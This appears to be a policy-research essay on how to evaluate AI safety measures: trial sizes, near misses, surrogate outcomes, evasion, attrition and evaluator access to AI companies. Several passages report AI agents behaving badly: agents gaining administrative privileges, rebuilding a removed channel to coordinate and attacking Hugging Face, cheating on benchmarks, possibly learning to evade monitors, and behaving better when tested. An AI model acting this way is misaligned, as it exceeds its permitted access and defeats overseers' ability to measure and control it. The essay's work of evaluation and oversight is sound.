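If a harm occurs once per 100,000 user-years, where a user-year is one person using the system for one year, a five-year trial would need about 940,000 people in each group, even if nobody dropped out. The largest chatbot companies have enough users for this, but most others don't.

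Halving a serious harm would also be an unusually good result. Detecting a 20 percent reduction takes about 640 events, or 35 million user-years per group at the same rate. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95 percent power for studies of whether AI helps people cause harm, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. With that much power, detecting a halving takes about 117 events and 7.8 million user-years per group.

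Researchers can reduce the number of hospital records they need by studying only people at high risk. Suppose a classifier flags the 1 percent of users who account for half of all cases. Their yearly rate is then 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 100,000, and a trial needs records for about 94,000 flagged users per group instead of 4.7 million users. To find that many, the company must have about 9.4 million users in each group, twice as many as before, because the trial ignores the half of cases that the classifier misses. But requesting records for 188,000 people in total is far more practical than requesting them for about nine million.

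### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as an agent trying to delete a customer's records and failing because it lacked permission. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so a study can detect changes in them much sooner.

Near misses are also easy to miscount, because a better monitor detects more of them. Suppose agents attempt 500 forbidden actions a year and the company's monitor detects 100. A new monitor deters half of the attempts and detects 80 percent of the remaining 250. Recorded near misses double from 100 to 200 even though attempts have fallen by half.

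Evaluators can avoid this by running the same detection software over logs from before and after the change, and by checking how many known cases it misses. AISI did this check when it measured cheating by AI models in its tests. It used another AI model to read each model's reasoning and actions, then compared the results with examples staff had found by hand. Because this method may still miss cases, AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

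Fewer near misses mean less harm only if the safeguard also prevents the dangerous ones. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 break-ins, of which 990 are clumsy and would have failed anyway. A monitor that stops 950 of the clumsy attempts and none of the 10 skilled ones cuts near misses by 95 percent without preventing any harm. Evaluators can look for this problem by recording how close each attempt came to succeeding and which protection finally stopped it, then analysing the most serious cases separately.

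The cause of a near miss can matter more than the number of near misses. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* describes how a service outage at OpenAI on July 4, 2026 revealed that AI agents in testing had gained administrative privileges on internal systems. OpenAI withdrew the privileges, fixed the affected system and continued training. It also removed a messaging platform that the agents had been using to help each other. Within days the agents had built another, and they later attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

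An evaluator who counted only outages might have thought the repair had worked. The agents' ability to coordinate was the more important finding, and it remained after the repair. Regulators who require near-miss reports should therefore ask companies to explain what made the event possible and to check later whether it could happen again.

### How often agents misbehave in tests

Researchers can also stage situations that tempt an agent to break the rules. Because they control the number of attempts, they can calculate how often it does. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on the Frontier Hazard Tracker, Gray Swan's public set of safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

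Smaller differences are harder to interpret, since 25 scenarios is a small sample however many times each model attempts them. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 percent of the time. If every scenario had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, and replacing that scenario could bring its score to zero.

Results vary considerably between tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* covers CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate of any model on CheatBench, at 11 percent, but that was more than double its rate on Gray Swan's tracker. The next-best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39 percent of the time. A regulator cannot learn from either test how often a model will cheat at a bank or in a hospital.

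Such tests are better suited to measuring the effect of a safeguard on one model. An evaluator can run the same model through the same scenarios with and without the safeguard, and repeat this every year. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. Evaluators could test such instructions cheaply in a staged trial before a larger study in real use.

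Harm can increase even when the rate of misbehaviour falls. If the cheating rate halves while companies give agents ten times as many tasks, the number of cheating incidents rises fivefold. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow even if the cheating rate stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect.

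### Predicting harm from early results

Near misses and cheating rates are surrogate outcomes, early measurements that researchers use to predict a later outcome. Usually the researcher has to judge how much each one matters. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) replace that judgment with a calculation that combines two datasets. One comes from an experiment that records who got the measure being tested and what happened soon afterwards. The other comes from people whose early and later outcomes are both known.

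The second dataset gives the surrogate index, which is the average long-term outcome of people with a given set of early results:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here Y is the long-term outcome, S stands for the early results, and X for characteristics that people had beforehand, such as age. The researchers calculate this predicted outcome for everyone in the experiment and compare the two groups:

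effect = E[μ(S, X) | measure] − E[μ(S, X) | no measure]

For example, suppose older records show that flagged chatbot users have a 3 percent risk of serious self-harm over three years. The risk is 1 percentage point lower for those who contact a helpline within a month, and 2 points higher for those who have another crisis in that time. In a one-month trial, a safeguard raises helpline contact from 20 to 30 percent and reduces repeat crises from 25 to 22 percent. The predicted effect is

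(−0.01 × 0.10) + (0.02 × −0.03) = −0.0016

or 16 fewer cases per 10,000 users over three years. Detecting the fall in repeat crises takes about 3,100 users per group. Detecting the effect on self-harm directly would take about 190,000 per group, and three years.

The method relies on the surrogacy assumption, which holds that once researchers know a person's early results and starting characteristics, also knowing whether that person had the safeguard would not improve their prediction of the long-term outcome. Here, that means the safeguard can affect self-harm only through helpline contact and repeat crises. The assumption fails if the safeguard also makes people hide their suicidal thoughts from everyone.

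The method also fails if something unrecorded, such as a supportive family, makes people both more likely to call a helpline and less likely to harm themselves. The older records would then exaggerate the benefit of calling. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for cases with hidden causes like this. Athey and colleagues' original method also requires that the experiment use random assignment or an equivalent, and that early and later outcomes be linked in the same way in both datasets. The link found in records from a 2024 chatbot may not hold for a 2028 one.

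The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the late 1980s, is a famous example of a surrogate outcome that misled. Heart attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, and CAST tested whether they would also save lives. The trial included only patients whose extra beats had stopped or greatly diminished on one of its drugs, so the treatment worked for all of them as measured by the surrogate.

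The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The drugs had made death about two and a half times as likely, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. Extra heartbeats did predict death, but the drugs also affected survival in some other way. Without a comparison of deaths, doctors could have gone on prescribing the drugs because the heart recordings looked better.

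CAST studied only people who had recently had heart attacks, which limits how widely its result applies. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied CAST's findings too broadly, to patients with quite different heart conditions.

Something similar to CAST could happen with AI agents. A developer might train a model until its monitor detects half as much cheating. Mazeika told IT Brew that training can inadvertently teach models to evade monitors. If that happened, the detected rate would fall while the real rate stayed the same or rose, and staff might give the model more freedom because its record looked good.

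Surrogates can also work well. Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training experiment in California, where they could compare its estimates with the actual long-term results. Outcomes from the first six quarters were enough to predict the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35 percent smaller than those from measuring the long-term outcome directly. But early employment is closely related to later employment, while the link between cheating on a coding test and sabotaging a power grid is much less certain.

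More precise estimates can also be misleading. Sigerson and colleagues warn that confidence intervals from a surrogate index leave out the uncertainty about whether its assumptions hold. Athey and colleagues show that evaluators can't test the surrogacy assumption with the two datasets alone, because nobody in the experiment has a recorded long-term outcome. Evaluators therefore need to follow at least some randomised groups for years to check the predictions. A regulator could act on the surrogate index after the first year, provided it revisits the decision when the actual outcomes arrive.

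### A catastrophe that has not happened

No outcome study can show how much a safety measure reduces the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. As long as no AI system has helped someone start a pandemic, for example, the number of AI-caused pandemics is zero with or without the measure. A pandemic would also harm people in both groups of a trial, so comparing the groups would not reveal the measure's effect.

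A few years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that the risk is low. We can observe only one world, so each year provides a single observation. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few observations, but an exact calculation shows that five years without a catastrophe are consistent, at the 95 percent level, with a yearly risk of up to 45 percent. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, which may not hold because AI systems become more capable every year.

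Evaluators can still test parts of the argument for a measure, for example by hiring experts to attack a safeguard. Kaur shows that the value of such a test depends on how well it separates dangerous systems from safe ones. If the attackers would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones, a failed attack divides the odds that the system is dangerous by nine. If they would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous systems and 85 percent of safe ones, a failed attack lowers those odds by only a third.

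The team has to practise on a system known to be dangerous to find the first of those percentages, and Kaur notes that developers almost never report the result. A failed attack would also be less informative if the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they use safer tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute task only if it predicts performance on other, related tasks, for instance by explaining more than a quarter of the variation. That could still leave almost three-quarters unexplained, and nobody can ethically check the prediction against the real task.

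A regulator that requires protections against catastrophe will have to justify them with this kind of indirect evidence and with reasoning about how a disaster could unfold. It should not describe the protections as proven to reduce catastrophic risk, and it should not drop them because a five-year study recorded no catastrophes in either group.

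## Keeping a study valid while models, safeguards and users change

Over a five-year study, a company will probably replace its model several times, adjust the safeguard even more often, and lose many of the users it started with. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running studies of how AI affects people's performance at tasks such as laboratory work and programming. The interviewees described nine kinds of problem, most of which also occur in other trials. But Paskov and colleagues found little precedent for treatments that change during the study without anyone telling the researchers. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the list may leave out problems visible only from inside one.

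### A new model halfway through

One interviewee said a model had started refusing more requests while the team was still planning its experiment, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If both groups in a trial switch models on the same day, the comparison remains fair, though it now covers two models. If the treatment group switches first, researchers can't separate the effect of the safeguard from the effect of the new model.

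*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that had to deal with new models and then with a delay in publication. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Because the models' safety classifiers were switched off, the trial helps to show how much harm such classifiers could prevent.

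In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the control group. Only nine people succeeded in total, and the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a substantial effect is still possible.

OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial, and the AI group got access to them at the 28th and 35th of the 39 sessions. Because Hong and colleagues recorded these dates, readers can see that the result mostly describes models from early summer 2025. The paper appeared 180 days after the last session, when people were already using newer models. Hong and colleagues warn that the result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, since models are improving and novices are getting better at using them.

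One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, drew five lessons from it. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out during the trial. Staff were harder to find than money. The trial cost $1.9 million but took four people more than a year. Trials of expert teams will be harder still. A trial can also underestimate what people will eventually do with a model, because participants are still learning to use it. The organiser therefore recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

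The organiser proposes a large trial about every six months, to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. If regulators needed constant evidence, a continuous trial could recruit new participants as models appear. But this works only if companies can respond to bad results. A company can strengthen the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

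Slow trials are only part of why evidence is out of date. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication. In 62 percent of trials, the developer had stopped updating that family of models. Among families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies, so the researchers blame the choice of model rather than the length of trials. However, that comparison included only 22 trials and left out those most likely to have been delayed, because a slow trial is more likely to end up with a discontinued model. Still, trials could stay more current if their designs allowed the model to change.

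### A safeguard that keeps being adjusted

A safeguard can change while the product keeps its name. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) notes that requests triggering the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could go to another model, Opus 4.8. Researchers studying users flagged by those safeguards might therefore attribute Opus 4.8's replies to Fable 5.

Users notice updates too. In *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026), Munira and Manikonda matched 210,840 reviews of the Character.AI app to the version available at the time. Average ratings rose and fell between versions, and stricter content filters were a recurring complaint in the negative reviews. Reviewers aren't typical users, and the study can't show that any update caused a change in ratings. But the complaints show why outside evaluators need to know what a company changed. *Living with AI Companions*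 followed Character.AI users between September 2024 and May 2026 without access to that information.

Suppose a crisis safeguard prevents 30 cases of self-harm a month for six months. The company then makes it less sensitive, and it prevents 10 a month for the next six. A study that ignored the change would report an average of 20 a month, which is wrong for both versions. If the company logs the date of the change, evaluators can estimate the two effects separately. But each estimate uses half the data, so the difference between them has four times the variance of the overall average. In this example the difference is also 20, so detecting it takes four times as many users as detecting the average effect.

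Companies in a study should therefore make all changes except urgent fixes together, on a few dates each year. The log should record the model version, the classifier's threshold, the wording of the message, any backup model, and which group got each change. Many researchers don't even record the model version. Only seven of the 40 evaluations that Iacono audited identified it precisely, and half of the randomised trials that Bin Tareaf and colleagues checked didn't specify it.

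Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested that companies guarantee researchers a fixed model version for the length of a study. This suits a trial lasting a few weeks, but over five years it would leave participants with an outdated and perhaps less safe system, and the results would apply to a product nobody else was using.

### When the control group is protected too

People in an AI trial can open another chatbot, whereas a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug elsewhere. Researchers call it contamination when a control group gets the treatment. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network, but four of its 76 members still reported occasional use. Excluding those four didn't change any conclusion. Researchers can't control what ordinary users do for five years, and rival apps may add similar safeguards in that time, some because state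 laws require it.

If the outside protection works equally well and the people who find it have average risk, then

measured effect = true effect × (t − c)

where t is the share of the treatment group with protection and c is the share of the control group with similar protection from elsewhere. Suppose a safeguard cuts self-harm from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, but 40 percent of the control group gain equivalent protection. The control group's rate falls to 0.92 percent, and the measured effect shrinks from 0.2 to 0.12 percentage points. A trial would need about 93,000 flagged users per group to detect this, instead of 35,000.

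Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommended ending a study with an amnesty, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Evaluators should use the answers to estimate c, but keep everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis.

A safeguard may still be useful even if its measured effect shrinks to zero. If every app shows a crisis message, removing it from one app may do little harm because users still see it on the others, but removing it from all of them could do a lot. A regulator considering repeal of an industry-wide rule needs to know the effect of removing the message everywhere, which a trial can't measure once its control group sees the message on other apps.

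People may also refuse to risk ending up in the control group. This undermined a METR experiment on programmers, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. In early 2025, METR had found that AI tools made experienced developers take 19 percent longer to complete tasks. It began a new experiment that August with 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one.

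By then, some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they were withholding tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to report how long each task took. AI appeared to save returning developers 18 percent of their time and new ones 4 percent, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR judged the data unreliable and likely to understate the benefit.

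This bias could be large. For example, a developer might have six tasks that each take 10 hours without AI and 9 with it, and four that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. Over all ten tasks, AI saves 56 percent of the time. If the developer withholds the four longer tasks, the measured saving is only 10 percent. A trial of age checks could be biased in the same way if the parents who most wanted the checks refused to join.

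Becker and colleagues suggest running shorter experiments with better pay, or giving everyone the same fixed task. They also consider randomising developers instead of tasks, which would stop people withholding tasks but put more of them off joining. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot in which everyone had AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Evaluators could compare two versions of a safeguard in the same way but, as in the Koko trial, they wouldn't learn whether either version is better than having no safeguard.

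### Users who learn ways round it

There is little long-term evidence on how people evade AI safeguards, although Australia's age limit shows that users can get round a rule within months. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected complete novices to gain little from AI at first and much more after six months of practice. People trying to evade a safeguard might also improve with practice. But in the biology trial, participants with AI found it less useful in week eight than in week two, and those who used it more were no more successful at growing cells.

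If a safeguard halves the risk for everyone who doesn't evade it, and evaders have average risk, it cuts total harm by 47.5 percent when 5 percent of users evade it. When 40 percent do, it cuts total harm by only 30 percent. Evaluators should therefore report the effect for each year as well as the average, and keep evaders in the analysis.

Evaluators could track how evasion develops by paying a new group of ordinary users every few months to try to get round the safeguard, with the same instructions and time limit each time. They could also retry the methods that worked in earlier rounds. If those methods stop working but new testers succeed as often as earlier groups did, the company has blocked known methods without making the safeguard harder to get round.

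### People who leave

If a share r of participants stays from each survey to the next, the number left after k further surveys is

N_k = N_0 × r^k

where N_0 is the number at the start. The table shows how many people a study must recruit to have 1,000 left after five yearly follow-ups.

| Share staying each year | Share left after five years | Recruits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 1,300 |
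| 80% | 33% | 3,100 |
| 50% | 3% | 32,000 |
| 37% | 0.7% | 144,000 |

The last row uses the one-year rate from the Character.AI study. That rate is probably too pessimistic for later years, because the least committed participants tend to leave first.

That study lost most of its participants because about 704 of the 1,182 were no longer active on Prolific, the website that had recruited them for paid surveys. The researchers couldn't contact them any other way because, in line with Prolific's policies, they had collected no personally identifiable information. Of the remaining 478, 92 percent answered. Recruiting people through an organisation that can still reach them years later would probably have helped more than higher payments.

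The odds of returning for the follow-up fell by 37 percent for each standard deviation of more intensive chatbot use at the start, and by 27 percent for each standard deviation of higher well-being. The follow-up therefore under-represented the heavy users who may concern regulators most.

The researchers tried to adjust for this with a Heckman selection correction. They first estimated each person's chance of returning from their answers at the start. They then added a term to the model of the later outcome:

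E[y_i | returned] = x_iβ + ρσλ_i, where λ_i = φ(z_iγ) ÷ Φ(z_iγ)

Here y_i is the outcome, such as well-being, and x_iβ is the part of it that measured traits predict. Φ(z_iγ) is the estimated chance of returning, and φ(z_iγ) is the height of the normal curve at the same point. This makes λ about 0.2 for someone with a 90 percent chance of returning and 1.75 for someone with a 10 percent chance. A person who returned against the odds probably had some unrecorded reason, such as more free time. σ is the spread of the unrecorded influences on the outcome, and ρ is their correlation with the unrecorded reasons for returning.

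The correction assumes that the unrecorded factors follow a joint normal distribution and that the model of who returns is right. To be convincing, it also needs a variable that affects whether people return but has no other link to the outcome. The Character.AI study used the number of tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific. This strongly predicted who returned, but people who do many paid surveys might also be lonelier or poorer than others, which would bias the correction. The researchers accept that the correction can't remove all bias from unrecorded factors.

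In a randomised trial, evaluators can calculate how much the missing users' outcomes would have to differ from everyone else's to overturn the result. Suppose each group starts with 10,000 flagged users and 8,000 remain in each, with 80 cases of self-harm in the control group and 64 in the treatment group. If the missing control users have the same 1 percent rate as the rest of their group, they add 20 cases. The missing treated users would then need 36 cases, a rate of 1.8 percent, to cancel out the benefit. Evaluators could try hard to trace a random sample of the missing users and check whether the rate among the treated ones is close to 1.8 percent.

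### Designing for change

A study can stay valid when the model changes if the treatment is defined by what the safeguard must do. For example, the protocol could require that the next reply include a referral in at least 90 percent of cases where a user shows signs of suicidal intent. Bin Tareaf and colleagues similarly recommend treating the model as a replaceable component. The definition has to be fairly strict, because a kind referral and a blunt one may have very different effects. Evaluators should run every new version through the same test conversations before it enters the study.

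Evaluators can also randomise people again when a major new model comes out. In this invented example, half of each original group gets the safeguard with the new model. The figures are cases of self-harm per 10,000 users over the following year.

| | Safeguard on with new model | Safeguard off with new model |
|---|---|---|
| On with old model | 72 | 90 |
| Off with old model | 80 | 100 |

Among people who never had the safeguard before, it prevents 20 cases with the new model. Among people who don't have it now, those who used to have it have 10 fewer cases than those who never did, so some of the earlier benefit lasts. A trial that kept its original groups would compare 72 cases with 100 and couldn't separate the safeguard's current effect from the lasting effect of earlier use.

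When people are repeatedly re-randomised, few keep the same treatment for long. After four rounds, only one person in 32 would have had the safeguard throughout, too few for a good estimate of its long-term effect. Evaluators should therefore keep part of each original group on its first treatment.

A platform trial goes further by adding and dropping treatments under one protocol. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which began in March 2020, randomly assigned hospital patients with Covid to usual care alone or with one of several treatments. In June 2020, its organisers stopped enrolling patients for hydroxychloroquine because it didn't reduce deaths, and announced that the steroid dexamethasone did. Dexamethasone became part of usual care, so as the organisers kept adding drugs, they tested whether each one improved on care that already included it.

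A platform trial could compare several chatbot safeguards with one control group in the same way. With 35,000 flagged users per group, testing three safeguards would need 140,000 people, compared with 210,000 in three separate trials. The organiser of the biology trial also found that most costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once a team has recruited its participants.

Evaluators should compare a safeguard added in year three only with control users assigned from year three onwards, because the background rate of harm may have changed. They also need to write down in advance when they will drop a safeguard, because repeated checks produce more false positives. If they test the data at five evenly spaced points, each at the 0.05 threshold, a safeguard with no effect has about a 14 percent chance of appearing to have one.

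### Which results outlast the model

Findings about what a model can do largely go out of date when the model is replaced. In METR's pilot, replacing one Claude model with a newer one nearly halved the time people needed. Iacono also expects findings about refusals and costs to go out of date quickly, but expects findings about trust, learning and how institutions adopt AI to last longer. Nobody has yet tested this proposed classification.

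The biology trial contains both kinds of finding. Its 5.2 percent success rate with AI is specific to the models of mid-2025. The 6.6 percent rate without AI should be useful for longer, because it helps to settle a disagreement about how capable novices are. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 percent. The 6.6 percent rate will also become outdated as people's skills and available tools change.

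For a crisis safeguard, evaluators can separate the effects that depend on the model from those that depend on people. Suppose the safeguard detects 60 percent of 10,000 users in crisis, leads a tenth of those detected to call a helpline, and prevents one case of self-harm for every 20 extra calls. It would then produce 600 extra calls and prevent 30 cases. If a new classifier detects 80 percent, the prediction rises to 800 calls and 40 cases. Testers could measure the new detection rate in days, while the figures for calls and self-harm might come from a study that took years.

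The prediction assumes that newly detected users will respond like the others, which may be wrong if their distress is milder or better hidden. Mukundan and colleagues argue that anyone who applies a result to a new period or setting should have to justify doing so. A short trial of helpline calls among the newly detected users would provide some of that justification.

Evaluators can also reuse older data. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes a design called BRIDGE, which treats earlier trials of an AI risk model as partial evidence about its successor. Suppose an old and a new crisis classifier each flag 10,000 users, with 8,000 in common. If the message and the users' circumstances haven't changed, the old trial still applies to those 8,000, and a new trial can focus on the 2,000 whom only the new classifier flags.

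Old results are much less useful if the safeguard starts to work differently. If a chatbot connected users directly to a counsellor instead of showing a helpline number, evaluators could learn little about the new version from past data on how many people called. They would have to test it as a new treatment.

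## Data access, consent and independence from the company

Only the company that runs a chatbot can switch a safeguard on for some users and off for others. It also holds the logs of who saw a crisis message and what they typed next. How far a regulator can trust a study depends on how much of this control the company shares.

| | Company runs the study | Outsiders work with its permission | Regulator compels access |
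|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the measure | Company | Company, following an agreed plan | Usually nobody, as researchers get existing data |
| Who sees the outcomes | Company | Outsiders, as far as the agreement allows | Approved researchers |
| Who can publish | Company | Outsiders, often with redactions | Researchers, within confidentiality rules |

### When a company studies itself

Company studies are quick and cheap, but the company can choose which ones to publish. Suppose it tests 20 useless safeguards at the 0.05 threshold. Each has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to reduce harm, so there is a 40 percent chance of at least one apparent success. If the company publishes only its successes, readers can't tell a chance result from a real improvement. Registering every trial publicly before it starts would show readers which trials went unpublished.

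Court filings made public in November 2025 describe a study that Meta began in 2020 with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs allege that Meta buried the finding, while Meta says it ended the work because the method was flawed. Meta never published the study, so outsiders could not judge the method when the results came in.

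### The 2020 election experiments

Meta gave outsiders a much larger role in its experiments on the 2020 US presidential election. Two academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team and chose 15 other researchers. Meta covered the costs but didn't pay the academics. The teams registered their analyses in advance, and the lead academics had the final say over the papers. Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds.

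Tens of thousands of users agreed to take part, and Meta randomly assigned them to different versions of their feeds for three months around the election. One experiment replaced the usual algorithmically ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Users who got this feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes didn't change detectably. Removing reshared posts reduced people's knowledge of the news without affecting polarisation. Cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third also left attitudes unchanged.

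In a separate experiment, about 35,000 people accepted payment to leave Facebook or Instagram, some for six weeks and the rest for one week. Leaving Facebook for longer reduced political participation, mainly online, but had little effect on polarisation.

These are good estimates of what happens when a few people's feeds change for three months. They can't show the effects of years of such feeds, or of changing everyone's feed at once.

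Michael Wagner, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In *Science* in 2023, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but didn't recommend the arrangement as a model, calling it "independence by permission". Meta's staff knew what data the company held, but the academics couldn't request data they didn't know existed. Only Meta's staff could work with the raw data.

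In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues raised a problem that this kind of dependence makes more likely. Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking algorithm around the election, partway through the experiments. The researchers estimated that the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds fell by about a quarter. People with the usual feed were therefore seeing less untrustworthy news than normal, which could make the normal algorithm seem better at keeping out misinformation than it is.

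The random assignment was still sound, and the experiment fairly compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm Meta was using at the time. The dispute is about whether the result also applies to the algorithm Meta used before and after. The change log a company keeps for evaluators should therefore include emergency changes.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies began offering outside evaluators deeper access in late 2026. These evaluators examine models and safety practices rather than what happens to users, but the terms of their access are a likely starting point for negotiating a longer study.

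When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

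Anthropic gives METR more freedom than it gives other evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Even METR can't see customer data, which protects users' privacy but also means METR couldn't use its access to find out whether a crisis safeguard helps anyone.

The right to publish was contentious. The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

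A company can redact much of the evidence even when an evaluator is free to publish its conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a project separate from the embedded team's work. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list which important evidence it couldn't discuss. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help other companies go faster.

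That reason would rarely apply to a trial of a crisis message. The company and the evaluators could agree before the trial to always publish the number of people in each group, the number harmed and the number lost to follow-up. The company could still withhold details such as how its classifier works.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms under which Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo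 can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce will publish a record of the access it requested and the requests OpenAI refused. Long studies should do the same, because a series of refusals could show that a company is steering evaluators away from a problem.

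Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo itself considers the access too limited for a credible embedded assessment.

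Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects to OpenAI approving members of the research teams. Screening people who will see trade secrets is reasonable if the company has to give a reason for each rejection. The company's power to set the scope is a bigger threat to independence. thezvi, who welcomes the pilots as a first step, points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

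Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is justified for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but much less so for a finding that a safeguard doesn't work, particularly if a regulator is about to decide whether to require it. Contracts should therefore set a maximum delay and let evaluators brief the regulator in the meantime.

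Pilots that last weeks or months also leave evaluators dependent on the company for the next invitation. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models, which they could withdraw after a critical report. The company should commit at the start of a five-year study to providing data throughout, and pay any costs into a fund it doesn't control. The academics working with eSafety are more independent in one respect, because they can publish without the regulator's approval.

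### What a regulator can compel

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers obtain internal data without relying on the company's goodwill. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge.

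If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Its request must suggest an alternative. Companies that break the Act risk fines of up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025, so there is little experience of how well they work.

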